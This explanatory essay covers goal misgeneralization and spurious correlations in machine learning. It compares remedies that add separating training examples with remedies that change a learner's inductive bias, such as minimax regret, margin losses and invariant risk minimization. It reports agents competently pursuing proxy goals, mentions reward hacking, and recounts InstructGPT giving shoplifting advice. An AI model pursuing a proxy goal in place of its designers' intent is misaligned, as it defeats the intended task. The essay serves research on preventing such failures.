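# Training data diversity and inductive bias as remedies for spurious goal correlations

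## Goals, proxies and the two kinds of remedy

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or rewards, and more than one rule of behaviour usually fits the same training data. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a wrong rule and, in new situations, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the training signal was correct throughout. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. One agent was trained on video-game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it kept running there after the experimenters moved the coin.

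Image classifiers have a closely related problem. If cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but not in general.

Researchers have two broad remedies for spurious goal correlations. They can add training cases in which the right goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour, or they can change the learner so that it prefers the right goal when the data fit both. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses both remedies and calls neither a complete solution. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides methods for language models into those that modify the training examples and those that reshape the training objective, and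 treats the two as complementary.

### A robot and a red box

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it brings the red box out of a room, and 0 otherwise. The intended goal is "fetch the red box", which the designers want and the training signal rewards. But in training, the box is nearly always at the north wall. "Go to the north wall and bring back whatever stands there" is a proxy goal because it leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but quite different behaviour in a room with another layout.

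If the box were at the north wall in all 1,000 training episodes, an agent pursuing either goal would score 100%, and the training record would not distinguish the two. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the two goals have exactly the same set of best policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. Shah and colleagues describe the situation as two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well.

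Suppose the box is somewhere else in 20 of the 1,000 episodes. These 20 are separating examples, training cases in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour. A robot pursuing the intended goal still scores 100%, while one pursuing the proxy fails 20 times and scores 98%. This two-point difference is small. A robot that drops the box in 3% of episodes loses more reward from dropping it than it would from pursuing the proxy, and a training run that stops within two points of the best possible score may well produce a robot that pursues the proxy.

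An example that separates one pair of goals may leave others tied. If the box stood by the south door in all 20 episodes, then "north wall, or the south door if the wall is bare" scores 100% again. If the room never contains a blue box, "fetch the box" and "fetch the red box" are still tied after all 1,000 episodes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies levels (generated layouts of a game or maze) relative to one intended goal and one proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than a chosen amount C. The definition is deliberately asymmetric and depends on whether pursuing the proxy loses intended reward, because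 training pushes against the proxy only when it does.

### Wrong goal, wrong reward, or plain incompetence

A robot that returns without the red box may have failed in any of three ways. Adding training examples that separate the goal from its proxy is the right remedy for only one of them.

Suppose the designers had rewarded the robot for bringing back any red object, and it returned with a mug. The robot would have scored well, but on the wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the system scores on its training reward. Under a misspecified reward, it scores high while doing something unwanted, whereas under goal misgeneralization it scores poorly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, draw the same line between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Usage elsewhere is looser, and *Measuring Reward Hacking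 and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) notes that writing on language models calls the broader family of failures "reward hacking".

A robot that fails through incompetence instead gets stuck behind a shelf. Shah and colleagues show the contrast in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which is a fair part of why people worry more about this failure than about ordinary breakdowns. Their definition of this failure therefore requires that the system still be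 able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. "Pursues" means only that the system's behaviour there amounts to doing some other task well, not that it has an inner wish or a stored representation of a goal.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned a proxy goal or was trained on a wrong reward. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This looks like a proxy goal, "be informative", applied where it should not be. But the people who rated its training answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such an answer, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. This matters for the data remedy because an example that separates the intended goal from the proxy helps only if its reward is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that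 it is, and concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

### Three things that go by the name of "more data"

The robot's designers could collect more of the same data, such as 100,000 episodes with the box at the north wall in each, but both goals would still score 100%. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a simple class of models that learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. These models still rely on spurious features even with unlimited data from the same distribution. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes the accompanying neural-network experiment, in which the researchers reversed the spurious correlations at test time. Accuracy was around 25%, worse than guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs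 to 128,000.

The designers could instead vary irrelevant details, such as the floor color, the lighting and the robot's starting corner, while leaving the box at the north wall. The two goals would still coincide 100% of the time, but the robot would get better at crossing unfamiliar rooms, which isn't entirely welcome. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained without one tends to memorize action sequences and flounder when something changes. Variety in irrelevant details can therefore turn a harmless failure into competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' own experiments, the games generated a new layout for every level, and the agents still learned proxies.

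The third thing is separating examples, and only they distinguish the two goals. The box's position is, strictly speaking, also an irrelevant detail, since "fetch the red box" does not mention it, but the proxy depends on the position and not on the floor colour. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from a collection of more than a million robot recordings from which policies still learned shortcuts. They advise collectors to vary both task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors, independently of each other. Varying the box's position independently of everything else produces separating examples even if nobody has identified the proxy.

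The same reasoning applies to domain randomization, the standard practice of training on situations drawn at random from a fixed, broad distribution. Randomizing the floor colour gives no separating examples for the north-wall proxy, but randomizing which of four walls the box stands at makes three quarters of the episodes separating examples. Breadth helps to the extent that it covers the right details, and Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty as anticipating all of them. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learned to book restaurants instead of whatever its user preferred. The people assembling its training data would not have thought to include situations with a pandemic.

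### Where inductive bias sits

Every learner has some inductive bias, a preference it needs in order to generalize from a finite training set to new inputs. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) derives this from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm generalizes well on every distribution.

The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training on the pooled data. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write it, ERM picks the predictor f with the smallest average error

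(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training cases, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. For the 1,000 north-wall episodes this average is the same under both goals, so the formula leaves a tie. The machinery that carries out the minimization breaks it, and engineers can intervene in that machinery at several points.

Changing the architecture is the most direct way to change a model's inductive bias. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the locations changed. A convolutional network,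 which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, cannot take that shortcut by design. For the red-box robot, the equivalent would be to remove its compass, but the same change would ruin a robot whose job was to inspect the north wall. In general, this remedy helps only to the extent that the bias matches the intended goal.

Regularization adds a penalty or constraint to training to favour some solutions over others. For example, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights generally produces a sparse solution that relies on few features. This helps the robot only if "red box" takes fewer features to detect than "north wall", and the wall could easily take fewer.

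The training objective also biases what a network learns. With cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Geirhos and colleagues point to a modified version that forces the network to use all the available information. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, adds its own bias. Stochastic gradient descent favors simple functions, and large learning rates strengthen the bias towards simple patterns shared across many examples.

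Earlier training can also influence which goal an agent learns. A robot that already recognizes boxes from a previous task may learn "fetch the red box" more readily than one trained from scratch. The size of this effect is largely an empirical question, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies by comparing agents from more than 100 different training pipelines.

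### How the remedies overlap

*On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) defines an inductive bias as a preference among solutions that is independent of the observed data, so a new training case is never a bias. Others use the term more broadly. Geirhos and colleagues include the training data among the factors that determine a model's bias, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts data augmentation (making extra cases by altering existing ones) as an inductive bias because somebody must know which alterations are safe. An engineer who digitally moves the red box to other walls in the robot's training images applies both remedies at once.

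A more important overlap is that many methods for changing the learner need separating examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) sorts the training cases into groups and minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average error. The robot's episodes can be split into the 980 with the box at the north wall and the 20 where it was elsewhere. Weighting the two groups equally cuts the proxy's score from 98% to 50% without any new episodes, and on the worse group alone the proxy scores zero. If there were no separating examples, there would be only one group, and Group DRO would reduce to ERM. Invariance penalties, which reward a model for relying on relationships that hold across several data sources, similarly need sources that differ in how useful the proxy is.

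Someone also has to know which 20 episodes those are. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods for image classifiers, and all but one required group labels, which are rarely available in practice. Some methods that the study didn't test guess the groups instead. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the cases the first got wrong.

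### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires equal information about the proxy. The engineer who removes the robot's compass and the one who moves the box 20 times both know about the north wall. Comparing either with a colleague who randomizes floor colours without knowing about it mostly measures the value of that knowledge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply this principle to a benchmark of handwritten digits rotated by various angles. They rule out adding rotated digits to the training data, because the experimenters already know that rotation is what will change.

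The amount of data must also match, and the number of separating examples matters more than the total. If one method uses 20 labelled separating examples to retrain the last layer of a network, ordinary training should include the same 20.

Comparisons most easily go wrong during model selection, which means choosing the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust) and the version of the model to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz insist that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to do this. They gave each algorithm 20 random hyperparameter trials. When they allowed selection on data from the test distribution, they capped it at 20 queries and declined to call the result a valid benchmark. Even methods that train without group labels tend to need them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*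 (2025) reports that all the methods it compares rely on group information to pick the final model.

A validation set of 100 episodes, drawn like the training data, contains about two separating examples, so one lucky fetch makes a robot look 50% reliable when the box is away from the wall. Delzer and Bender found in their experiments that scarce minority cases made tuning unreliable. A larger validation set solves this problem, but its separating examples should be counted as data the method uses. For example, if researchers tune a regularizer on 500 separating examples and train on none, the total is still 500.

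## What can be proved when separating examples are rare

If the box stands at the north wall in every episode, no number of episodes can determine which goal the robot learns. Friedl and colleagues prove this for any training environment that is ambiguous between two goals, assuming that the goals diverge substantially, meaning that in some situation every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. A training procedure that may output any agent that behaves optimally on the training data may then output one that pursues the proxy elsewhere.

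The proof uses an agent that follows the best policy for the proxy in every situation. The proxy and the intended goal have the same best policies on the training data, so this agent is also optimal for the intended goal there, and the training procedure may output it. Outside training, the agent still follows the proxy and does very badly on the intended goal in at least one situation.

But the lemma assumes that the training procedure is indifferent between all agents with optimal training behaviour, which may not be true of real training. An inductive bias towards the intended goal would break that indifference. The lemma therefore shows that when the data is fully ambiguous, only inductive bias can favour the intended goal, not that inductive bias would fail to do so.

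### A few separating levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when a few training levels do separate the goals. A share α of the training levels and a share β of the levels the agent meets after training are separating. C is again the amount of intended reward that the agent can lose by pursuing the proxy in a separating level. Training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, and the trainers don't control which one. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

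Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy after training, and its intended return is then more than βC below the best possible. The proof constructs such a policy.

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so its behaviour in one level doesn't constrain its behaviour in another. In each separating level, pick behaviour that is best for the proxy and loses more than C of intended reward. The definition of a separating level guarantees that such behaviour exists. In every other level, pick any behaviour that is best for the proxy.
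2. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-separating levels, where whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In the separating levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is more than βC.

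Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, and that a perfect policy earns 1 in every level. The proxy policy earns 1 in 99% of the training levels and less than 0.2 in the others, so its average is between 0.990 and 0.992. Training accepts any policy that averages at least 0.98. After training, every level is separating, and the same policy earns less than 0.2.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. If a policy that always pursues the proxy loses only just over 0.8 in each separating level, it stays within the tolerance until α reaches about ε/C, or 0.025. Above that, it loses too much, but a policy that pursues the proxy only sometimes may not. At α = 0.1, for example, a policy that pursues the proxy in a fifth of the separating levels loses about 0.016 on average, which is still within the tolerance.

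The theorem is about what training permits, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model inductive bias, so a real training run with α = 0.01 might still find the intended goal.

### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Rare failures count for little in an average, so an obvious response is to stop averaging over a fixed distribution. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the same level. Minimax expected regret scores each policy by its expected regret on whichever distribution of levels is worst for it, and looks for the policy with the lowest score:

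min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where π is a policy, Λ a distribution over levels and G the expected regret under the intended goal.

Under Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best score is also within ε of the best possible intended return after training. This guarantee no longer depends on the share α. A policy that can observe the level can act optimally in each one, so the best achievable score is zero. A policy within ε of that score has an expected regret of at most ε on its worst distribution, and therefore at most ε on the levels it is given after training. In the worked example, the proxy policy's worst-case regret is above 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.02, and every policy within the tolerance earns at least 0.98 after training.

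Using regret instead of raw return matters here. If the box is locked behind a wall in one level, every policy earns zero there, and an objective based on the worst return doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's return, so it is zero for every policy in the impossible level, and that level doesn't affect the comparison.

This guarantee is useful only if training can reach separating levels. The designers don't have to recognize these levels or know what the proxy is, which is an advantage over removing the robot's compass. But the maximum regret is taken only over levels their generator can produce. If the generator always puts the box at the north wall, the proxy policy has zero regret on every level, and the situation is fully ambiguous again. The search for high-regret levels also has to work. If it comes only within 0.1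 of the maximum, the guarantee loosens from 0.02 to 0.12. In experiments, practical versions of the method failed when separating levels were too rare.

The reward must also be correct in the separating levels. This matters more here than in ordinary training because the method concentrates on those levels, and if the reward there is wrong, the guarantee holds for the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues show for question-answering systems that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, then, under some conditions on the environment, every agent with optimal training behaviour reproduces the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes.

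Finally, the proof assumes that the policy can see the level. Suppose that in some levels the box is behind one of two closed doors, the robot can open only one, and nothing indicates which. Even the best policy then has a worst-case expected regret of 0.5. A policy can therefore meet the objective without reducing its regret below 0.5 anywhere else, so the guarantee for a building without such doors weakens from 0.02 to 0.52. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective to address this.

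### Why a perfect training score doesn't settle it

A perfect score on a finite set of cases doesn't imply a perfect score on the distribution they came from, so we can't rely on the easy alternative suggested by Theorem 1, training until ε is practically zero. Large networks routinely fit every case in their training data, but many of them still rely on spurious features. In the 1,000 episodes with 20 exceptions, a network could score 100% by learning "fetch the red box" or by learning "go to the north wall" and memorizing the 20 exceptions.

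One reason to expect the second solution is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data with several features, each sufficient to predict the label. One feature needed a single straight boundary, while the others needed boundaries with several pieces. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. Adding further complex features to the data didn't reduce the networks' reliance on the simple one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

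Simplicity bias explains which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation may then keep it from learning the second. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. The effect depends on the margin, which is y·f(x) for a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output f(x). The margin is positive for a correct answer and grows with confidence. Under cross-entropy, each case's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once "north wall" has produced large margins on 980 cases, those cases contribute almost nothing to learning about red boxes.

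*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. When the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper also gives a small example with two curved clusters of points that nearly touch. If the clusters are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, with a margin of only 0.1, the network stops using the vertical axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer all failed to restore its use.

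The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on its outputs. In the equations, this removes the coupling, so a strong feature no longer holds back a weak one. It doesn't identify the right feature, though. If the data are fully ambiguous, a robot that has learned both "red box" and "north wall" could still follow the wrong one when they conflict. The paper also notes that starvation can be useful, because it prevents overfitting when the dominant feature is the right one.

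### The cost of memorizing exceptions

Under starvation, the network still has to fit the 20 exceptions that the proxy doesn't explain. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that networks with more than enough parameters to fit the training data are biased towards memorizing as few cases as possible. Suppose the robot's camera misjudges the box's colour in 100 of the 1,000 episodes. The network would then have to memorize 100 cases if it learned "fetch the red box" but only 20 if it learned "go to the north wall", so this bias favours the proxy.

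Their proof uses a linear classifier with an intended feature, a spurious feature and a large number of pure noise features. The noise features make memorization possible, since each training case has its own nearly unique noise pattern. With enough of them, training converges to the maximum-margin solution, which is equivalent to the smallest weights w that give every case a margin of at least 1. For n training cases, of which n_min are exceptions, the costs compare as follows:

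- using the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b·n_min
- using the intended feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c·n

Here a, b and c are positive constants that don't depend on the number of cases. The first quantity grows only with the number of exceptions. The second grows with the size of the whole dataset, because the intended feature is noisy and misleading in a constant fraction of all cases. When exceptions are rare enough, the model relies on the spurious feature, and error on the worst group is at least two thirds. The theorem applies only when at most one case in 2,001 is an exception, but simulations with 10% exceptions showed the same pattern.

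Experiments on photographs showed the same thing. In the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces, images are labeled blond or not blond, and blond men are rare. Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight in training and varied the size of the network. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks fitted all the training data but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

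The extra weight did so little because a maximum-margin solution depends on where the training cases lie, and weighting a case more heavily doesn't move it. Throwing away common cases until the groups were equal in size worked much better. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, with an average error (11.1%) no worse than that of the small network trained on everything. This procedure adds no separating examples, but it leaves fewer common cases, so a network that uses the intended feature has less of that feature's noise to memorize. The *share* of separating examples can therefore matter as well as their number.

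### When the intended feature is perfect

Sagawa and colleagues' proof requires the intended feature to be noisier than the spurious one. In many tasks it isn't. For example, a cow's shape is enough to identify it as a cow. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study tasks where the intended feature always predicts the label correctly and the spurious feature usually does. In the simplest version, both features take just two values, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious one. They found two reasons why this result fails.

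The first, geometric skew, comes from the shape of real data. A classifier needs larger weights to fit many images than to fit a few, probably because a larger collection contains more hard cases. It can therefore save on weights by using the spurious feature for the majority and the intended feature only for the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using the intended feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. With the spurious feature coded as +1 or −1, its weight w_sp in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

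1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces a typical case's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to zero.

The second reason, statistical skew, is that training takes too long to correct an early mistake. If the spurious feature is right in 98% of cases, the first update raises its weight 96% as much as it raises the weight of a perfect intended feature. Later updates reverse this, but by then most cases have large margins and so have little effect on the weights. The ratio of the spurious to the intended contribution shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

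To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced image dataset and then copied the majority cases until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copying changed neither the geometry nor the set of distinct exceptions, but networks trained on the skewed version still relied more on the spurious feature.

### Changing the margin

Using a smaller model does not necessarily prevent this failure. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found it in a linear model with 300 parameters and 1,000 training cases. One input always gave the right label. Another, the shortcut, was right 90% of the time but had values ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. The trained model classified every training case correctly, but when the researchers reversed the shortcut's correlation, the model's accuracy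 was below 40%, worse than guessing.

The large values matter because a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the intended feature. Maximizing the margin favours small weights, so it favours the shortcut, and small weights spread over the noise inputs are enough to classify the exceptions correctly. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut's values are large enough, there are few enough exceptions and there are enough noise inputs, and that it can happen with fewer parameters than training cases.

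They propose training for uniform margins instead, with a loss that falls until the margin reaches a target and then rises. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the common cases than on the exceptions, so evening out the margins pushes it away from the shortcut. In their linear setting, with more cases than parameters, a classifier with exactly equal margins on all training cases must use only the intended feature.

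This follows from counting equations. Each training case supplies one linear equation for the weights, and putting all the weight on the intended feature solves all of them. With more cases than weights, there is generally no other solution. A single exception is enough for this, unlike in the results above. With no exceptions, the shortcut and the intended feature are the same input on two scales, so putting the weight on either one can solve the equations, and the case is fully ambiguous again.

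Puli and colleagues report that losses of this kind also reduced reliance on shortcuts in image and text tasks, without labels for the shortcut during training. But the theory assumes that the intended feature determines the label. If the robot's camera sometimes misjudges colours, "red box" doesn't produce equal margins, and the argument no longer applies.

### How the strength of a penalty affects reliance

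Squared error already discourages overshooting, because it rises when predictions are too large as well as when they are too small. As this might suggest, ordinary least-squares regression avoids spurious features when it has no regularization penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse data in which the label depends on a core (intended) feature plus noise, while a spurious feature is merely correlated with the core one. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking how far the prediction still follows the original label. With no penalty and more cases than parameters, expected reliance is exactly zero. By contrast, the preference-learning models of Moya, Semendinger and colleagues keep relying on spurious features even with unlimited data.

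Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, and this changes the picture. Weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one have squares that add up to 1. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the sum is only 0.68, and the predictions barely change if the two features usually agree. The penalty therefore moves some of the weight onto the spurious feature. For two single-number features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and unlimited data, the formula for ridge regression gives:

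| Penalty λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

As the penalty gets stronger, reliance on the spurious feature rises and then falls, as in Bombari and Mondelli's general result. The fall is little improvement, because a very strong penalty shrinks every prediction towards zero, and reliance on the spurious feature relative to the core feature keeps growing.

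Engineers normally choose λ by testing on new data from the same source. With limited data, a small penalty reduces this test error because it stops the model from fitting noise in the labels, so the best λ is above zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data relative to the number of inputs and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the best λ lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising with λ. Ordinary test error doesn't reveal this reliance, because a blue background helps to identify boats as long as boats in the test photographs tend to have one.

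Setting λ to zero doesn't reliably stop larger models from relying on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than training cases makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit. In one experiment, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh function, and the model still clearly relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear function it was 0.005, and the model relied on the feature almost not at all.

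Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger regularization improved worst-group error in large models, though it raised average error somewhat. The two findings are compatible because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues counted errors on the exceptions more heavily, so once a strong penalty deterred memorization, the model had to get the exceptions right some other way. Bombari and Mondelli's regression counts all errors equally, so errors on a few exceptions add little to the loss compared with how much spreading the weights reduces the penalty. A penalty on the weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether anything else in training makes errors on the separating examples count heavily.

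## Invariant risk minimization and how many environments it needs

The penalties in the previous section apply to pooled training data. But data usually come from several places, and a proxy may work better in some than in others. Suppose the robot trains in two buildings, and the box stands at the north wall in 90% of episodes in one and 80% in the other. "Fetch the red box" works equally well in both, while the success rate of "go to the north wall" changes. An engineer who records which building each episode came from can use this difference without knowing that walls matter.

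In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, known as IRM. They call each source of data an environment. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Researchers normally shuffle such photographs together, which discards the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies between countries.

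### The objective and the penalty

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns an input, such as a photograph, into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The method looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

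Here Rᵉ is the average error (the "risk") in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ keeps the background, the best classifier in the 90% country relies more on green than the best one in the 80% country, so no single w is best in both. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, one classifier can be best everywhere.

This is a two-level problem, because checking any candidate Φ means solving a separate minimization in each environment. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

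min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a single number, fixed at 1 throughout training, that multiplies it. The slope (the derivative with respect to w) measures how fast the error in environment e would change if every prediction became slightly more or less confident. A slope of zero means that no small rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

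We can fix w because an opposite change to Φ can undo any change to w. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that using a single fixed number for w is enough to express the constraint.

### The coloured digits

Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that identifies every digit correctly scores only 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green, making colour a proxy for the intended feature, shape. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

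On the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the task to these two signals and calculate what ordinary training learns. Shape, colour and label each take the value +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the predictor with the lowest pooled error outputs about −0.31, so it follows colour. This makes it wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

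The same simplified task shows how the penalty works. The best predictor that uses colour alone multiplies colour by 0.7. The best multiplier would be 0.8 in the 90% environment, because colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases and disagrees in 10%, and 0.6 in the 80% environment. The slopes of the error are therefore 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07 and 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = +0.07. These cancel in a pooled average, so ordinary training does not change the predictor further. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, so they do not cancel. For shape, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both environments, so both slopes are zero.

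| Predictor | Error in 90% environment | Error in 80% environment | Total error | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.510 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0 |

Colour has the lower total error by 0.24. Once λ exceeds about 24.5, the penalty outweighs that advantage and shape wins.

Arjovsky and colleagues report that a neural network trained on real images in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

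These are good results, but the way the settings were chosen helped. As Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and selected a network based partly on its accuracy in the test environment. A designer who doesn't know what will change has no such test set. Held-out cases from the training environments are a poor substitute, because colour predicts the label better than shape there too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that when only training environments guided the choice, ordinary training and IRM both scored about 52% on a benchmark version of the task, close to guessing.

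### What the environment labels add

The coloured digits contain plenty of separating examples. Colour predicts the wrong label in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, and ordinary training uses all of these cases. The only extra information IRM uses is which environment each case came from. IRM is an inductive bias, a preference for stable relationships over merely accurate ones, but it has no effect unless the data are diverse in a particular way, with the spurious correlation varying in strength between environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, the colour predictor's slopes would be zero in both, and IRM would choose colour as well.

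This demands less than Group DRO's usual form, which requires someone to mark which cases go against the proxy. Group DRO doesn't work here if the environments are used as its groups. In the table above, the colour predictor's error in its worse environment is 0.325 and the shape predictor's is 0.375, so minimizing the worst environment's error still favours colour. In the experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a network trained this way reached only 22.3% accuracy on the test environment.

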